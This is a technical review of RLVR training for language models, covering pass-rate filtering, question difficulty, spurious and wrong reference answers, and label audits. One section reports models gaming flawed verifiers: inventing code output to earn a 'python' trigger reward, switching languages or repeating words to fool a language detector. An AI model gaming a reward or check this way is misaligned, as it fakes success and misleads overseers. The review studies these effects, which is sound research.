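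The reward in this experiment is a weighted share of criteria met, so eight responses to the same question will rarely all earn exactly the same reward, and the filter probably helped for reasons other than removing groups where they do. Zhang and colleagues found that careless rewriting produces questions about documents the model cannot see, such as a customer's complaint email, and every sampled response then fails every criterion. Their rewriting method is meant to prevent this, but a minimum pass rate would remove any of these questions that got through.

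The filter can't have saved rollouts here. Training used about 61,000 rollouts in roughly one pass over the questions. If one in three candidate questions passed the filter and measuring each candidate took four rollouts, screening took 96,000.

### Easy questions keep answers short

Dropping easy questions may make a model's answers longer. Harder questions usually need longer solutions, so a model trained only on them gets most of its rewards for long answers and may learn to write them even when shorter ones would be enough.

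Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, tried to prevent this by giving extra weight to moderately easy questions. They measured pass rates for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning model, with sixteen rollouts per question. They dropped questions the model always solved but included an unusually large share of those it solved most of the time. They also limited responses to about 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and gave no reward to responses without a final answer.

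The mechanism depends on this limit. On a moderately easy question, most rollouts reach the correct answer within the limit, but some fail because they hit it. Training therefore makes concise solutions more probable, and this effect carries over to harder questions. Very hard questions contribute little because nearly all rollouts fail or hit the limit. At the start of training, more than 15% of responses hit the limit, but this share soon fell sharply.

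In a shorter second stage, Bounhar and colleagues trained the model on about 14,500 harder questions, with the same limit. They then tested it, allowing up to 42,000 tokens.

| Test | Accuracy before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Average tokens before | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 21,090 | 9,368 |
| Omni-MATH, hardest problems | 4.6% | 35.8% | 47.4% | 29,642 | 11,612 |
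| MATH-500 | 97.6% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 5,466 | 3,162 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 67.2% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 8,882 | 6,290 |
| GSM-Plus (school word problems) | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.0% | 1,792 | 1,893 |

Answers became much shorter on every test except the easiest, where they were already short. Most of the shortening happened in the first stage, when the AIME score also fell by 13 points. Training on harder questions in the second stage recovered most of that loss without making the answers longer. The model's average accuracy rose by 6.8 points, entirely because of gains on the Omni-MATH problems. On those problems, the original model scored far below weaker models and used nearly 30,000 tokens on average, so it may often have reached the token limit before answering.

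Bounhar and colleagues argue that easy questions shape the policy because they supply most of the reward. This argument is incomplete, since GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a high average doesn't produce a large update. Their printed formula suggests another explanation. It divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so each token of a correct 2,000-token solution gets five times the weight of each token of a correct 10,000-token one. On easy questions, where most rollouts are correct, this favours short solutions. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for the effect they observed.

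The experiment also has no control run with the same token limit but without the extra easy questions, and the limit alone could have led the model to finish sooner. The results show that a model can keep most of its accuracy with answers about half as long, but not how much the easy questions contributed.

Bounhar and colleagues took 256 questions that the model had never solved within 16,000 tokens and raised the limit to 42,000. The model then solved some of them. A filter that removes never-solved questions can therefore remove some that the model failed only because its rollouts were too short.

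### What easy, medium and hard questions reinforce

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes experiments that trained two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, separately on easy, medium and hard mathematics questions. The researchers sorted the questions by the starting model's results in eight attempts. Hard questions were those it failed all eight times.

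Of the three difficulty levels, medium questions produced the largest gains and hard questions the smallest. Easy questions produced smaller gains than medium ones, but the gains were stable. Training on easy and medium questions together gave the best results, so including easy questions didn't hold training back. This combination also outperformed the full dataset, which shows that removing the hard questions helped.

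The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to look for changes inside the models. This second network rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They built the list from a model trained on all the questions and used it to compare the other models. Training on easy questions strengthened features linked to direct calculation and short answers, and the responses became shorter. This fits the result of Bounhar and colleagues. Training on medium questions strengthened features linked to computation, checking a proof and drawing a conclusion.

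Training on hard questions produced the most new features, 35 compared with 5 for easy questions and 4 for medium ones. But many of the features that grew stronger concerned surface details, such as the letters that name points in geometry, while features linked to reasoning weakened. These links are only correlations. The researchers identified reasoning features by their activity on a chosen list of words typical of reasoning, so a feature may reflect how a solution is worded more than how the model found it.

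They also trained models on one question at a time, using ten questions from each group. Easy and medium questions usually preserved or improved accuracy on other questions. A few hard questions helped, but many lowered accuracy, sometimes below its level before training.

One cause was lucky answers. On a geometry problem, one rollout contained only the correct answer, 40, and the verifier accepted it. When a rollout like that is the only success in eight, it gets an advantage of +2.65, so training strongly rewards guessing. The researchers also listed mismatches between question and answer as a problem, which may include some wrong reference answers.

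### Learning from questions the model always solves

A developer who wants to keep questions the model always solves can add a second reward that varies between correct rollouts. In *INTELLECT-2*, for example, the prompt specifies a number of thinking tokens, and the reward falls by 0.0003 for each token the response is over or under. A correct response that is 2,000 tokens off gets a reward of 0.4 instead of 1. Always-solved questions can then train the model to control its length, though they still can't train it to be more accurate.

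*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* proposes using the model's internal features instead. When all rollouts in a group are right, or all are wrong, the method ranks them by how active their reasoning features are and uses the ranking as the reward. Training this way gave an average score of 38.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training on the full dataset. The gain can't be attributed to always-solved questions, because the method also uses the substitute reward for all-wrong groups and changes how strongly training affects individual tokens. Since the features depend on words typical of reasoning, a policy might learn to use those words more often without reasoning any better.

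### Further training on solved questions can narrow the range of solutions

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to drop many more questions. After RLVR, a model is usually more accurate on a single attempt, but given hundreds of attempts it often solves fewer questions than it did before training, because correct solutions it used to find occasionally have become too unlikely to appear.

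They attribute this to the policy learning from its own rollouts. Suppose a model solves a question with algebra in 60% of attempts, with a drawing in 20%, and fails in the other 20%. Rewarded rollouts use algebra three times as often as drawing, so training strengthens algebra more. After many updates, the model may hardly ever try a drawing, even on a question where only a drawing works.

If success means being right at least once in many attempts, a question that the model answers correctly in even one of eight rollouts is effectively solved. At a pass rate of 1/8, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about one in 700 trillion. Further training on the question can only narrow the range of solutions the model produces, which Chen and colleagues call overtraining.

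One experiment trained a 7B mathematics model on about 7,500 questions for roughly 20 passes, with eight rollouts per question. During training, the share of questions the model solved in at least seven of the eight rollouts rose from 16% to 64%. Nearly all the improvement came in the first five passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of questions solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

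They also tested ignoring easy groups during training. Each cell in the table gives single-attempt accuracy followed by the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Test | Before training | Trained on all groups | Ignoring always-solved groups | Ignoring groups with six or more successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 76.2 / 94.4 | 73.6 / 96.0 |
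| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 36.5 / 77.6 | 37.9 / 77.2 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 32.6 / 80.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.2 / 60.0 | 9.7 / 53.3 |

Ignoring easy groups preserved a wider range of solutions but usually lowered single-attempt accuracy. On MinervaMath, ignoring always-solved groups lowered it by 6.3 points. Someone who asks a question once wants the higher single-attempt accuracy, while someone who can generate hundreds of solutions and check them automatically may prefer the wider range.

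These results don't transfer directly to GRPO. The algorithm tested here gives each correct rollout a positive reward and each wrong one a negative reward, without subtracting the group's average, so it learns from always-solved groups, which have no effect in GRPO when correctness is the only reward. Chen and colleagues also trained with GRPO, and the share of AIME questions solved within 256 attempts still fell, from 53.3% to 46.7%. Always-solved groups can't have caused that drop, so mixed groups must have. With GRPO, dropping always-solved questions should neither cause nor fix the narrowing, but also dropping questions solved six or seven times in eight might reduce it.

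A developer can also stop training earlier. Stopping after five passes instead of twenty lowered single-attempt accuracy by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the benchmark, but it recovered about half of the loss at 256 attempts on MinervaMath and more than half on OlympiadBench. It also saves three quarters of the rollouts, which none of the online filters do.

### Training only on the hardest questions

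The experiments disagree about the value of training on questions that the model never solves. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, training only on questions that the starting model failed in all eight attempts did worse than training on the full dataset on all five benchmarks. The average was 30.9% compared with 36.7%, and accuracy on MinervaMath fell from 25.4% to 15.8%. However, Chen and colleagues found that updating only on groups with no successes raised the share of questions solved within 256 attempts on difficult benchmarks above the starting model's. Updating only on groups with more successes tended to lower that share, and the loss grew with the number of successes.

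The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. The first measured accuracy on a single attempt, while Chen and colleagues measured success within 256 attempts. The first used a set of hard questions chosen before training. Chen and colleagues chose groups based on the policy's latest rollouts, so a question stopped contributing to training once the policy began to solve it.

The update rules also differ. Under GRPO, the model learns about a hard question only from rare successes, which may be guesses. Chen and colleagues use a rule that makes every wrong rollout less probable. This spreads probability over other answers without reinforcing any particular one, which is useful when sampling 256 times.

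They built a training method on this result. It weights each question by how much improvement would still raise the chance of solving it within 16 attempts, estimated from the question's last eight rollouts. The formula gives a weight of 6.0 to a question with no successes, 2.1 to one with a single success, and 0.7 to one with two. Questions with four or more successes get no update. Of the methods they tested, only this one solved at least as many questions as the starting model within 256 attempts on all four benchmarks, though GRPO was more accurate on a single attempt.

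Wrong reference answers would make this method risky. When the policy never gives the wrong reference answer, GRPO only wastes the rollouts. The method of Chen and colleagues would make all of those rollouts less probable, including the correct ones, and would give the question the largest weight. A developer who uses it therefore has a much stronger reason than one who uses GRPO to check the answers to never-solved questions first.

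Another approach is to try to make hard questions solvable before training on them. In the experiment with the 30.9% average, the researchers rewrote each hard question to give the answer, hide one of the original numbers and ask for that number. Training on the rewritten questions raised the average to 36.9%, about the same as training on the full dataset. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds important solution steps as hints and withdraws them one by one during training. This method raised a 1.5B model's average on six benchmarks from 55.5% to 62.6%, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the hints from the effect of filtering the questions.

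In some tasks, researchers favour easier examples. Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, trained models to draw a box around the object in a photograph that suits a person's stated purpose. They discarded every example that the model never solved, including those where failed rollouts earned different rewards because some boxes were only slightly misplaced and others missed entirely. The examples they chose were mostly easy to medium and amounted to only 5% of the data used for earlier supervised training. Accuracy still improved, though they also introduced new rewards, which may account for much of the improvement.

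### What the designs cannot show

Most of these experiments report one score per setting and don't measure how much repeated runs differ. Zhang and colleagues state that their results on legal, moral and narrative reasoning come from single runs. Chen and colleagues list two sets of scores for the same baseline method, which differ by about a point on most tests. Bounhar and colleagues' model reached about 70% on AIME during a training stage but scored 60% in the main evaluation after that stage, even though it was allowed longer answers. That gap is three questions, and many of the differences between neighbouring filters are no larger.

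The filter comparisons also used small, closely related models. They had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and nearly all were built on the Qwen family. Some of the gains may come from learning to present answers correctly. Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any of its boxed answers matched the reference, and this looser rule raised the untrained model's scores on every benchmark. A filter that speeds up this kind of learning in a small model might do little for a larger one that already follows the format.

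Finally, these experiments rely on correct reference answers, which matters most for hard questions. In the earlier example of 10,000 questions, 500 had wrong reference answers, and the model never solved 300 of those. If it also never solves 1,900 of the 9,500 questions with correct reference answers, 13.6% of the never-solved questions have a wrong reference answer, compared with 2.6% of the rest. A comparison of hard and medium questions would then also reflect this difference in how often the reference answers are wrong.

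Bounhar and colleagues partly checked the answers for their second stage by dropping questions on which three solutions from another model disagreed. But this check only detects when the other model is unsure, so it keeps a wrong reference answer if all three solutions repeat it. Nobody has repeated the hard-question experiments above with verified answers, so it is unclear how much of the harm comes from difficulty itself rather than from wrong answers.

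## Training experiments with wrong reference answers

Later experiments found clear losses from training on wrong reference answers, although several earlier ones, from 2025, had seemed to show that training tolerates them. The later experiments found losses partly because they used answers that were really wrong. If training did tolerate wrong answers, developers could skip the agreement filter and the work of checking what it flags.

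### Wrong answers that raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model built for mathematics, with rewards that had little to do with correctness. One run rewarded only wrong answers, and another gave rewards at random. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by one of the co-authors, lists the gains on MATH-500. Training with correct reference answers raised the score by 24.6 points, compared with 21.2 for wrong answers, 19.8 for rewarding any answer put in a box, and 15.8 for random rewards.

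Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, improved little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi note that even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

Random rewards can improve a model even though their upward and downward pushes on token probabilities should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that ignores further updates once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, so clipping never blocks an upward push, but it blocks downward pushes below 0.72. A token at 0.01 can reach the limit in both directions. Random rewards therefore make likely tokens more likely. In Qwen2.5-Math, this strengthens a tendency to write solutions in the style of Python code without running them, and the model happens to be more accurate when it does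 so.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, that the model had already seen the test. Its main evidence, which Gupta and Joshi cite, is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 questions from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers that retrieve memorised answers, but it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions the model had learned to solve.

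*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It finds that clipping has too small an effect to provide a learning signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. It also argues that its training questions don't appear in the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but a model that has memorised the test questions could improve regardless of which questions it trains on. Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved. Whichever explanation is right, a higher MATH-500 score for this model is weak evidence of the quality of the reference answers.

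### Reversed rewards on 40% of questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained the general model Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics questions and reversed the reward on a random share of them, giving every correct rollout 0 and every wrong one 1. The model scored about 5% on MATH-500 before training. Its best score was 75.85% with accurate rewards and 72.02% with 40% of questions reversed. With 50% reversed, the reward carries no information, and training collapsed.

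A 3B Qwen model also learned with 40% of questions reversed, though more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B's MATH-500 accuracy, however, fell to zero with only 30% reversed.

The Qwen result is less surprising than it looks. In GRPO, reversing all the rewards in a group reverses all the advantages. If 60% of questions push the policy the right way and 40% push it the wrong way, a fifth of the original push remains on average, and it still points the right way. (This is only approximate here, because Lv and colleagues used an older algorithm, PPO, which compares rewards with a second network's prediction instead of a group average.)

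The experiment was also an easier test than training on wrong reference answers. Lv and colleagues report 150 steps of 128 questions each, which together cover about a third of the 57,000 available, so the model had no chance to learn a particular wrong answer by repetition. Reversing the reward rewards all wrong answers equally, while a wrong reference answer rewards one specific mistake.

In both studies, most of the improvement didn't depend on correct answers. Lv and colleagues trained another copy of the model only to use phrases such as "first, I need to". It briefly reached 70.21%, but then its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer.

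| MATH-500 result | Reward for form only | Faulty reward | Accurate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, gain in points | 19.8 (boxed answer) | 21.2 (only wrong answers rewarded) | 24.6 |
| Lv and colleagues, best score | 70.2% (reasoning phrases) | 72.0% (40% of questions reversed) | 75.9% |

Checking correctness added only about five points in each study, and the faulty rewards produced roughly 30% of that gain. That percentage is imprecise because chance alone can move a score on 500 questions by about two points. But when a model gains this much just from learning how to present its work, wrong reference answers can do little damage.

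### Wrong answers that were right

Zhu and Kang read a random sample of 20 of the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used, and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the verifier had failed to recognise an equivalent form of the answer.

Zhu and Kang then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, listed every valid answer to each question, and a program removed any supposedly wrong answer that matched one. GPT-5 looked for matches that the program had missed. They checked 100 of GPT-5's decisions by hand, revised its instructions to address the errors they found, and found no errors in a fresh sample. The process removed 16.4% of the answers and left 12,769 questions.

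GPT-5 Pro makes mistakes, so some of the removed answers may really have been wrong, but removing them only made the set smaller. Any correct answers left in the set would matter more. If only 16.4% of the original answers were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time, so the check may have missed some. If it did, training on wholly wrong answers would probably do even more harm than the experiment showed.

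Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned-up wrong answers for three passes, with sixteen rollouts per question. Its accuracy was lower than after training on correct answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another American competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for boxing its answer.

The loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points on average at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. A loss of 1.5 points could easily be chance in a single comparison, though the steady trend makes it more believable. Responses also became shorter, falling on AIME from an average of 1,343 tokens with correct answers to 932 when all the answers were wrong. When the model had several attempts at each question, it solved fewer questions than before training, by up to 6.1 points.

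The correct answers hidden in the original set probably don't explain the whole difference between the two studies. Shao and colleagues found a gap of 3.4 points between wrong and correct answers on MATH-500, compared with 9.0 in Zhu and Kang's study. If the loss is roughly proportional to the share of wrong answers, making 16.4% of them correct would shrink the 9.0-point gap by only about 1.5 points. The stopping point of training may explain some of the rest, because the model that Zhu and Kang trained on wrong answers peaked around step 200 of 600 and then declined.

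### Why a model easily relearns its own mistakes

The wrong answers in this set came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, which reuses the reward scheme, describes them as the model's majority answers on questions where the majority was wrong. These were therefore the answers the policy already produced most often before training, so it could earn the reward without finding new ones.

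Suppose the policy gives the correct answer to a question in 20% of rollouts and one particular wrong answer in 50%. The pass rate starts at 0.2 if the reference answer is correct, but at 0.5 if the reference is that wrong answer. In the second case, nearly every group of rollouts provides a gradient, and each update makes the mistake more common. Zhu and Kang found that the average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong reference answers than with correct ones. The policy's choice of tokens also became less varied, so it was less likely to produce the correct answer.

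Such a question usually passes both filters when they use this model's own rollouts, as the earlier calculations showed.

Zhu and Kang also tested whether a better training algorithm could make up for wrong answers. They made half of the reference answers wrong and compared five alternatives to plain GRPO.

| Method | Main change to GRPO |
|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Removes biases caused by rescaling rewards and by response length |
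| TIS | Corrects for differences between the systems that generate rollouts and train on them, and uses dynamic sampling |
| PGFC | Adjusts the update for a known rate of reward errors |
| DAPO | Uses dynamic sampling and looser clipping for upward updates |
| SAPO | Replaces fixed clipping with a gradual limit |

None of them beat plain GRPO by more than two points on all the benchmarks at once, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct answers. They also did not increase the number of questions the model could solve in several attempts.

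Dynamic sampling is an online pass-rate filter, so it removes wrong answers that the policy never gives but keeps most of the active ones.

PGFC failed even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate, because it assumes that every reward is equally likely to be wrong. In this set, the reward was accurate on half of the questions and favoured a wrong answer on the other half, but PGFC applied the same correction, based on the average error rate, to both.

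### Human errors in 600 database queries

Human annotators' errors aren't selected from the policy's most common mistakes, so Zhu and Kang repeated the comparison with real annotation errors. One researcher proposed corrections for the 600 BIRD questions and another checked them until they agreed. They corrected 372 examples (62%). They also tested the models on a corrected version of the benchmark, because almost a third of the original test questions contained errors.

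They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, for ten passes over either the original or the corrected examples. Training on the original examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. PGFC again gave no consistent benefit, and it did significantly worse than plain GRPO on GPT-OSS-120B.

This is the most relevant result for developers, because the errors are real and the models include larger ones and one from the Llama family. If the loss is proportional to the share of wrong answers, it is 0.9 to 2.0 points per 10% of answers that are wrong, close to the 1.5 points in the mathematics experiment. This is only a rough guide, since few sets contain as many errors as this one.

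However, the comparison combines two kinds of harm. Some wrong queries taught the models mistakes, while others probably matched no rollout and left fewer useful questions. A third run on the 228 examples that needed no correction would have separated the two. It would also have shown how much a developer can gain by removing bad questions without correcting them, as most filters do.

### Errors that the policy learns to trigger

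In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) kept the reference answers correct and introduced different kinds of verifier error. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate and check any number of these, so the researchers could track true accuracy alongside the faulty reward at every step.

| Verifier error | Effect on true accuracy |
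|---|---|
| Rejects or accepts 20% or 50% of responses wrongly, at random | Rises more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises more slowly |
| Rejects every answer in English | Rises much more slowly |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stops rising early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stops rising early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

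False negatives slowed training because the policy first had to learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

False positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, nearly every rollout earned a reward after about 50 steps, so the groups no longer produced a gradient. A pass-rate filter would have dropped these questions as too easy, although many of the accepted answers were wrong.

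The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different ways of answering. After opening with "Certainly", the models usually solved the problem properly. To earn the reward for "python", they wrote something that looked like code and then made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with an accurate verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" as the trigger and 0.6% with "python".

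Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under a perfect verifier. In a group of four rollouts with two correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the trigger appears only in the two wrong rollouts, its conditional advantage is −1, and rewarding it trains the policy to answer incorrectly. If it appears only in the correct ones, its conditional advantage is +1, and rewarding it does little harm at first. Among triggers that were common before training, those with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, while those with a positive one tended to cause a plateau.

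This also helps to explain the results of Shao and colleagues. Strengthening code-like writing raised Qwen2.5-Math's score because that writing was associated with correct answers in the model, whereas in the sums experiment it was associated with made-up answers.

The error rate before training poorly predicted how much the errors harmed training. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer produced fewer false positives at first than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. The policy apparently learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

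### Conflicts that remain

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and argue that most of their conflicting results can be explained by whether the errors were random or learnable. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can lower final accuracy if training time is limited or a KL penalty restricts the policy. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. By this account, training tolerated the errors in Lv and colleagues' experiments because the rewards were reversed at random, but was damaged in Zhu and Kang's because the wrong answers followed the model's own mistakes.

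That settles the main dispute, but wrong reference answers don't fit neatly into either group. Gupta and Joshi class them as errors that the policy cannot exploit and that gradually reduce accuracy. But the 149% higher reward shows that the policy learned to match the wrong answers one question at a time, even though no single trick, like writing "python", earns the reward on every mislabelled question. The damage is probably limited because each mistake applies to only one question and correct reference answers to other questions counteract it.

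The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B also doesn't fit the theory of Rad and colleagues. With 30% of rewards reversed, training still pushes the model toward correct answers on average (J is 0.4), so the theory predicts slower learning rather than zero accuracy. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning, but that doesn't explain how weaker reasoning produces a collapse. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so most evidence that models tolerate wrong reference answers comes from models that may be unusually tolerant.

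Researchers also disagree about whether it is worse to reverse a whole group's rewards or individual ones. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards of whole groups because they expected individual errors to have little effect. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found individual errors more harmful. Reversing the rewards of up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than two points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

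Easy questions may explain this result. If all eight rollouts are correct and the verifier reverses all eight rewards, the rewards are still equal and the policy doesn't change. If it reverses only one, that correct rollout gets an advantage of −2.65. At a 10% error rate, the verifier reverses at least one reward in 57% of groups with eight correct rollouts. Dropping easy questions could then protect training from random verifier errors as well as save rollouts. But the same errors lower the measured pass rates of easy questions, so the filter keeps some of them. A rule that drops only questions with eight successes in eight would remove 43% of the questions the model always solves, while one that also drops seven in eight would remove 81%.

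In a further test, Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as reference answers. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its level before training. This is puzzling because the policy should hardly ever match such answers, so they should be inactive and only waste rollouts. One possible cause is that the policy occasionally matches one by chance. A single success in sixteen rollouts gets an advantage of +3.87, and if nearly all the other groups are uniform, these chance matches supply almost the entire gradient. Whatever the cause, training on a set made up almost entirely of inactive wrong answers may lower accuracy.

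### Correcting answers during training

Removing a mislabelled question also removes whatever the model could have learned from it. Yang and colleagues try to keep the question and correct its answer, using Online Label Refinement. The method builds on their finding that, early in training, training on correctly labelled questions also improves the policy's performance on mislabelled ones.

For the first few passes over the data, the method only records each question's majority answer and the share of rollouts that gave it. After that, it replaces the reference answer with the majority answer if two conditions hold. The majority's share must have risen by more than 0.05 per pass, measured as the slope of a line fitted to its history. The current majority answer must also have been the majority most often so far. Otherwise, the method uses the original reference answer. It reuses the training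 rollouts, so it adds almost no computation.

If the majority answer appeared in 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 of eight rollouts over the first five passes, its share rose by about 0.09 per pass, which is enough for the method to reject the reference answer. If it appeared in 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8, its share rose by only 0.04 per pass, and the reference answer stays. The method can therefore keep a wrong reference answer when the model is confident of the correct one from the start, which is the easiest case for an ordinary agreement filter to catch.

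Yang and colleagues tested the method on 800 mathematics questions with Qwen3-4B, which averaged 24.8% on six benchmarks before training. The inactive errors were wrong reference answers that the model was unlikely to produce, and the active errors were wrong answers taken from the model's own rollouts during training.

| Share of wrong answers | Inactive: GRPO | Inactive: with correction | Active: GRPO | Active: with correction |
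|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

The average gain was 3.6 points with inactive errors and 3.9 with active ones. In the test with 50% active errors, more than 90% of the majority answers that the method selected were correct. Dropping either condition lowered that share by about 20 points.

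However, the scores are erratic. With inactive errors, plain GRPO lost 5.8 points when the number of useful questions fell from 720 to 560, but only another 2.5 when it fell from 560 to 80. With active errors, the correction helped much more at 50% than at 30%. Differences between runs probably explain some of this.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. With half the answers wrong and active, a slope threshold of 0.05 raised the average from 35.5 to 41.9. A threshold of 0.025 gave 35.4, and 0.075 gave 36.8. Starting the corrections two passes earlier or later cut the gain from 6.4 points to 1.6. A developer with a new set of questions wouldn't know the best values in advance.

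The benefit was smaller on other models. With half of the answers wrong, the correction added 1.2 points for active errors and 0.3 for inactive ones on Qwen3-8B, and 1.1 and 0.7 on a Llama-based reasoning model. With a larger set of 4,000 questions, the correction still added 3.6 points for active errors and 5.6 for inactive ones on the 4B model.

Yang and colleagues also tried a standard method from image classification, which keeps the examples with the lowest loss on the assumption that their labels are correct. With active errors, it lowered the average from 35.5 to 18.1, well below the untrained model. In RLVR, a low loss often means that all the rollouts succeeded or all failed, so the method kept the questions that a pass-rate filter removes. They did not test dropping the questions that their rule flagged, so it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from correcting the answers and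 how much from not training on the wrong ones.

### When the majority is wrong

The method assumes that the correct answer is more common than any single mistake. If so, more rollouts make the majority vote more reliable, but they also make it more likely to select a mistake when the policy produces that mistake more often than the correct answer.

Hard questions are the most at risk of having a correct reference answer replaced with a wrong one. Suppose that the policy never gives the correct answer, but a common mistake grows from three to six of eight rollouts as its answers become more alike. No rollout earns a reward, so training on this question does not discourage the mistake. Both of the method's conditions hold, and it replaces the correct reference answer with the mistake. Training then rewards the mistake, making it even more common. A pass-rate filter that dropped never-solved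 questions would have prevented this.

With 90% active errors, plain GRPO ended at 21.7%, below the untrained model. The correction raised this only to 25.1%, about the same as the untrained model.

Studies that train on majority answers instead of reference answers show how a wrong answer can come to dominate the rollouts. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start, yet 92% of rewards were correct, because when the majority was wrong, most rollouts gave a different wrong answer and correctly received no reward. As the policy settles on one answer per question, more rollouts match the wrong majority and are rewarded. In another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the measured reward kept rising.

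Gupta and Joshi report that checking 20% of the questions against correct answers from an outside source prevented the collapse in one experiment, but only when they chose which questions to check instead of selecting them at random.

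## Audits of reference answers that models contradict

When a model contradicts a reference answer, someone has to work through the question to find out which is wrong. Several groups have done this for lists of suspect items. In the larger audits, about 4% to 87% of those items turned out to be errors. At 4%, a developer who overwrote every flagged answer would create far more errors than they fixed.

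### Images that every classifier gets wrong

The most complete evidence comes from photographs. ImageNet is a standard collection in which each picture has one of 1,000 labels, and two groups of annotators have relabelled its 50,000 validation images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, could therefore count the wrong labels in any subset. By the relabelling that Guo treats as primary, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. (By the other, 15.7% are.)

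Guo then applied the kind of screen that builders of hard benchmarks use, which keeps only the images that a set of models gets wrong. All 66 classifiers in the main group missed the same 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the set, and 61% of those had a wrong label. The share follows from a simple count:

θ = πc/f

Here π is the share of all images that are mislabelled, c is the share of mislabelled images that survive the screen, f is the share of all images that survive, and θ is the share of survivors that are mislabelled. With π = 0.111, f = 0.038 and θ = 0.61, c is about 0.21. The same values imply that only 1.7% of the correctly labelled images survived. The next table applies the formula to milder screens.

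| Screen | All images that survive | Mislabelled images that survive | Correctly labelled images that survive | Survivors that are mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| One classifier fails | 25% | 63% | 20% | 28% |
| Four models fail | 10.8% | 40% | 7% | 41% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 21% | 1.7% | 61% |

A correctly labelled image drops out as soon as one classifier identifies it correctly, while a mislabelled image drops out only if a classifier predicts the same wrong label, which happens less often. Going from one classifier to 66 therefore removes eleven in twelve of the correctly labelled images that remained after the first, but only two in three of the mislabelled ones. Each time the number of remaining images halved, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

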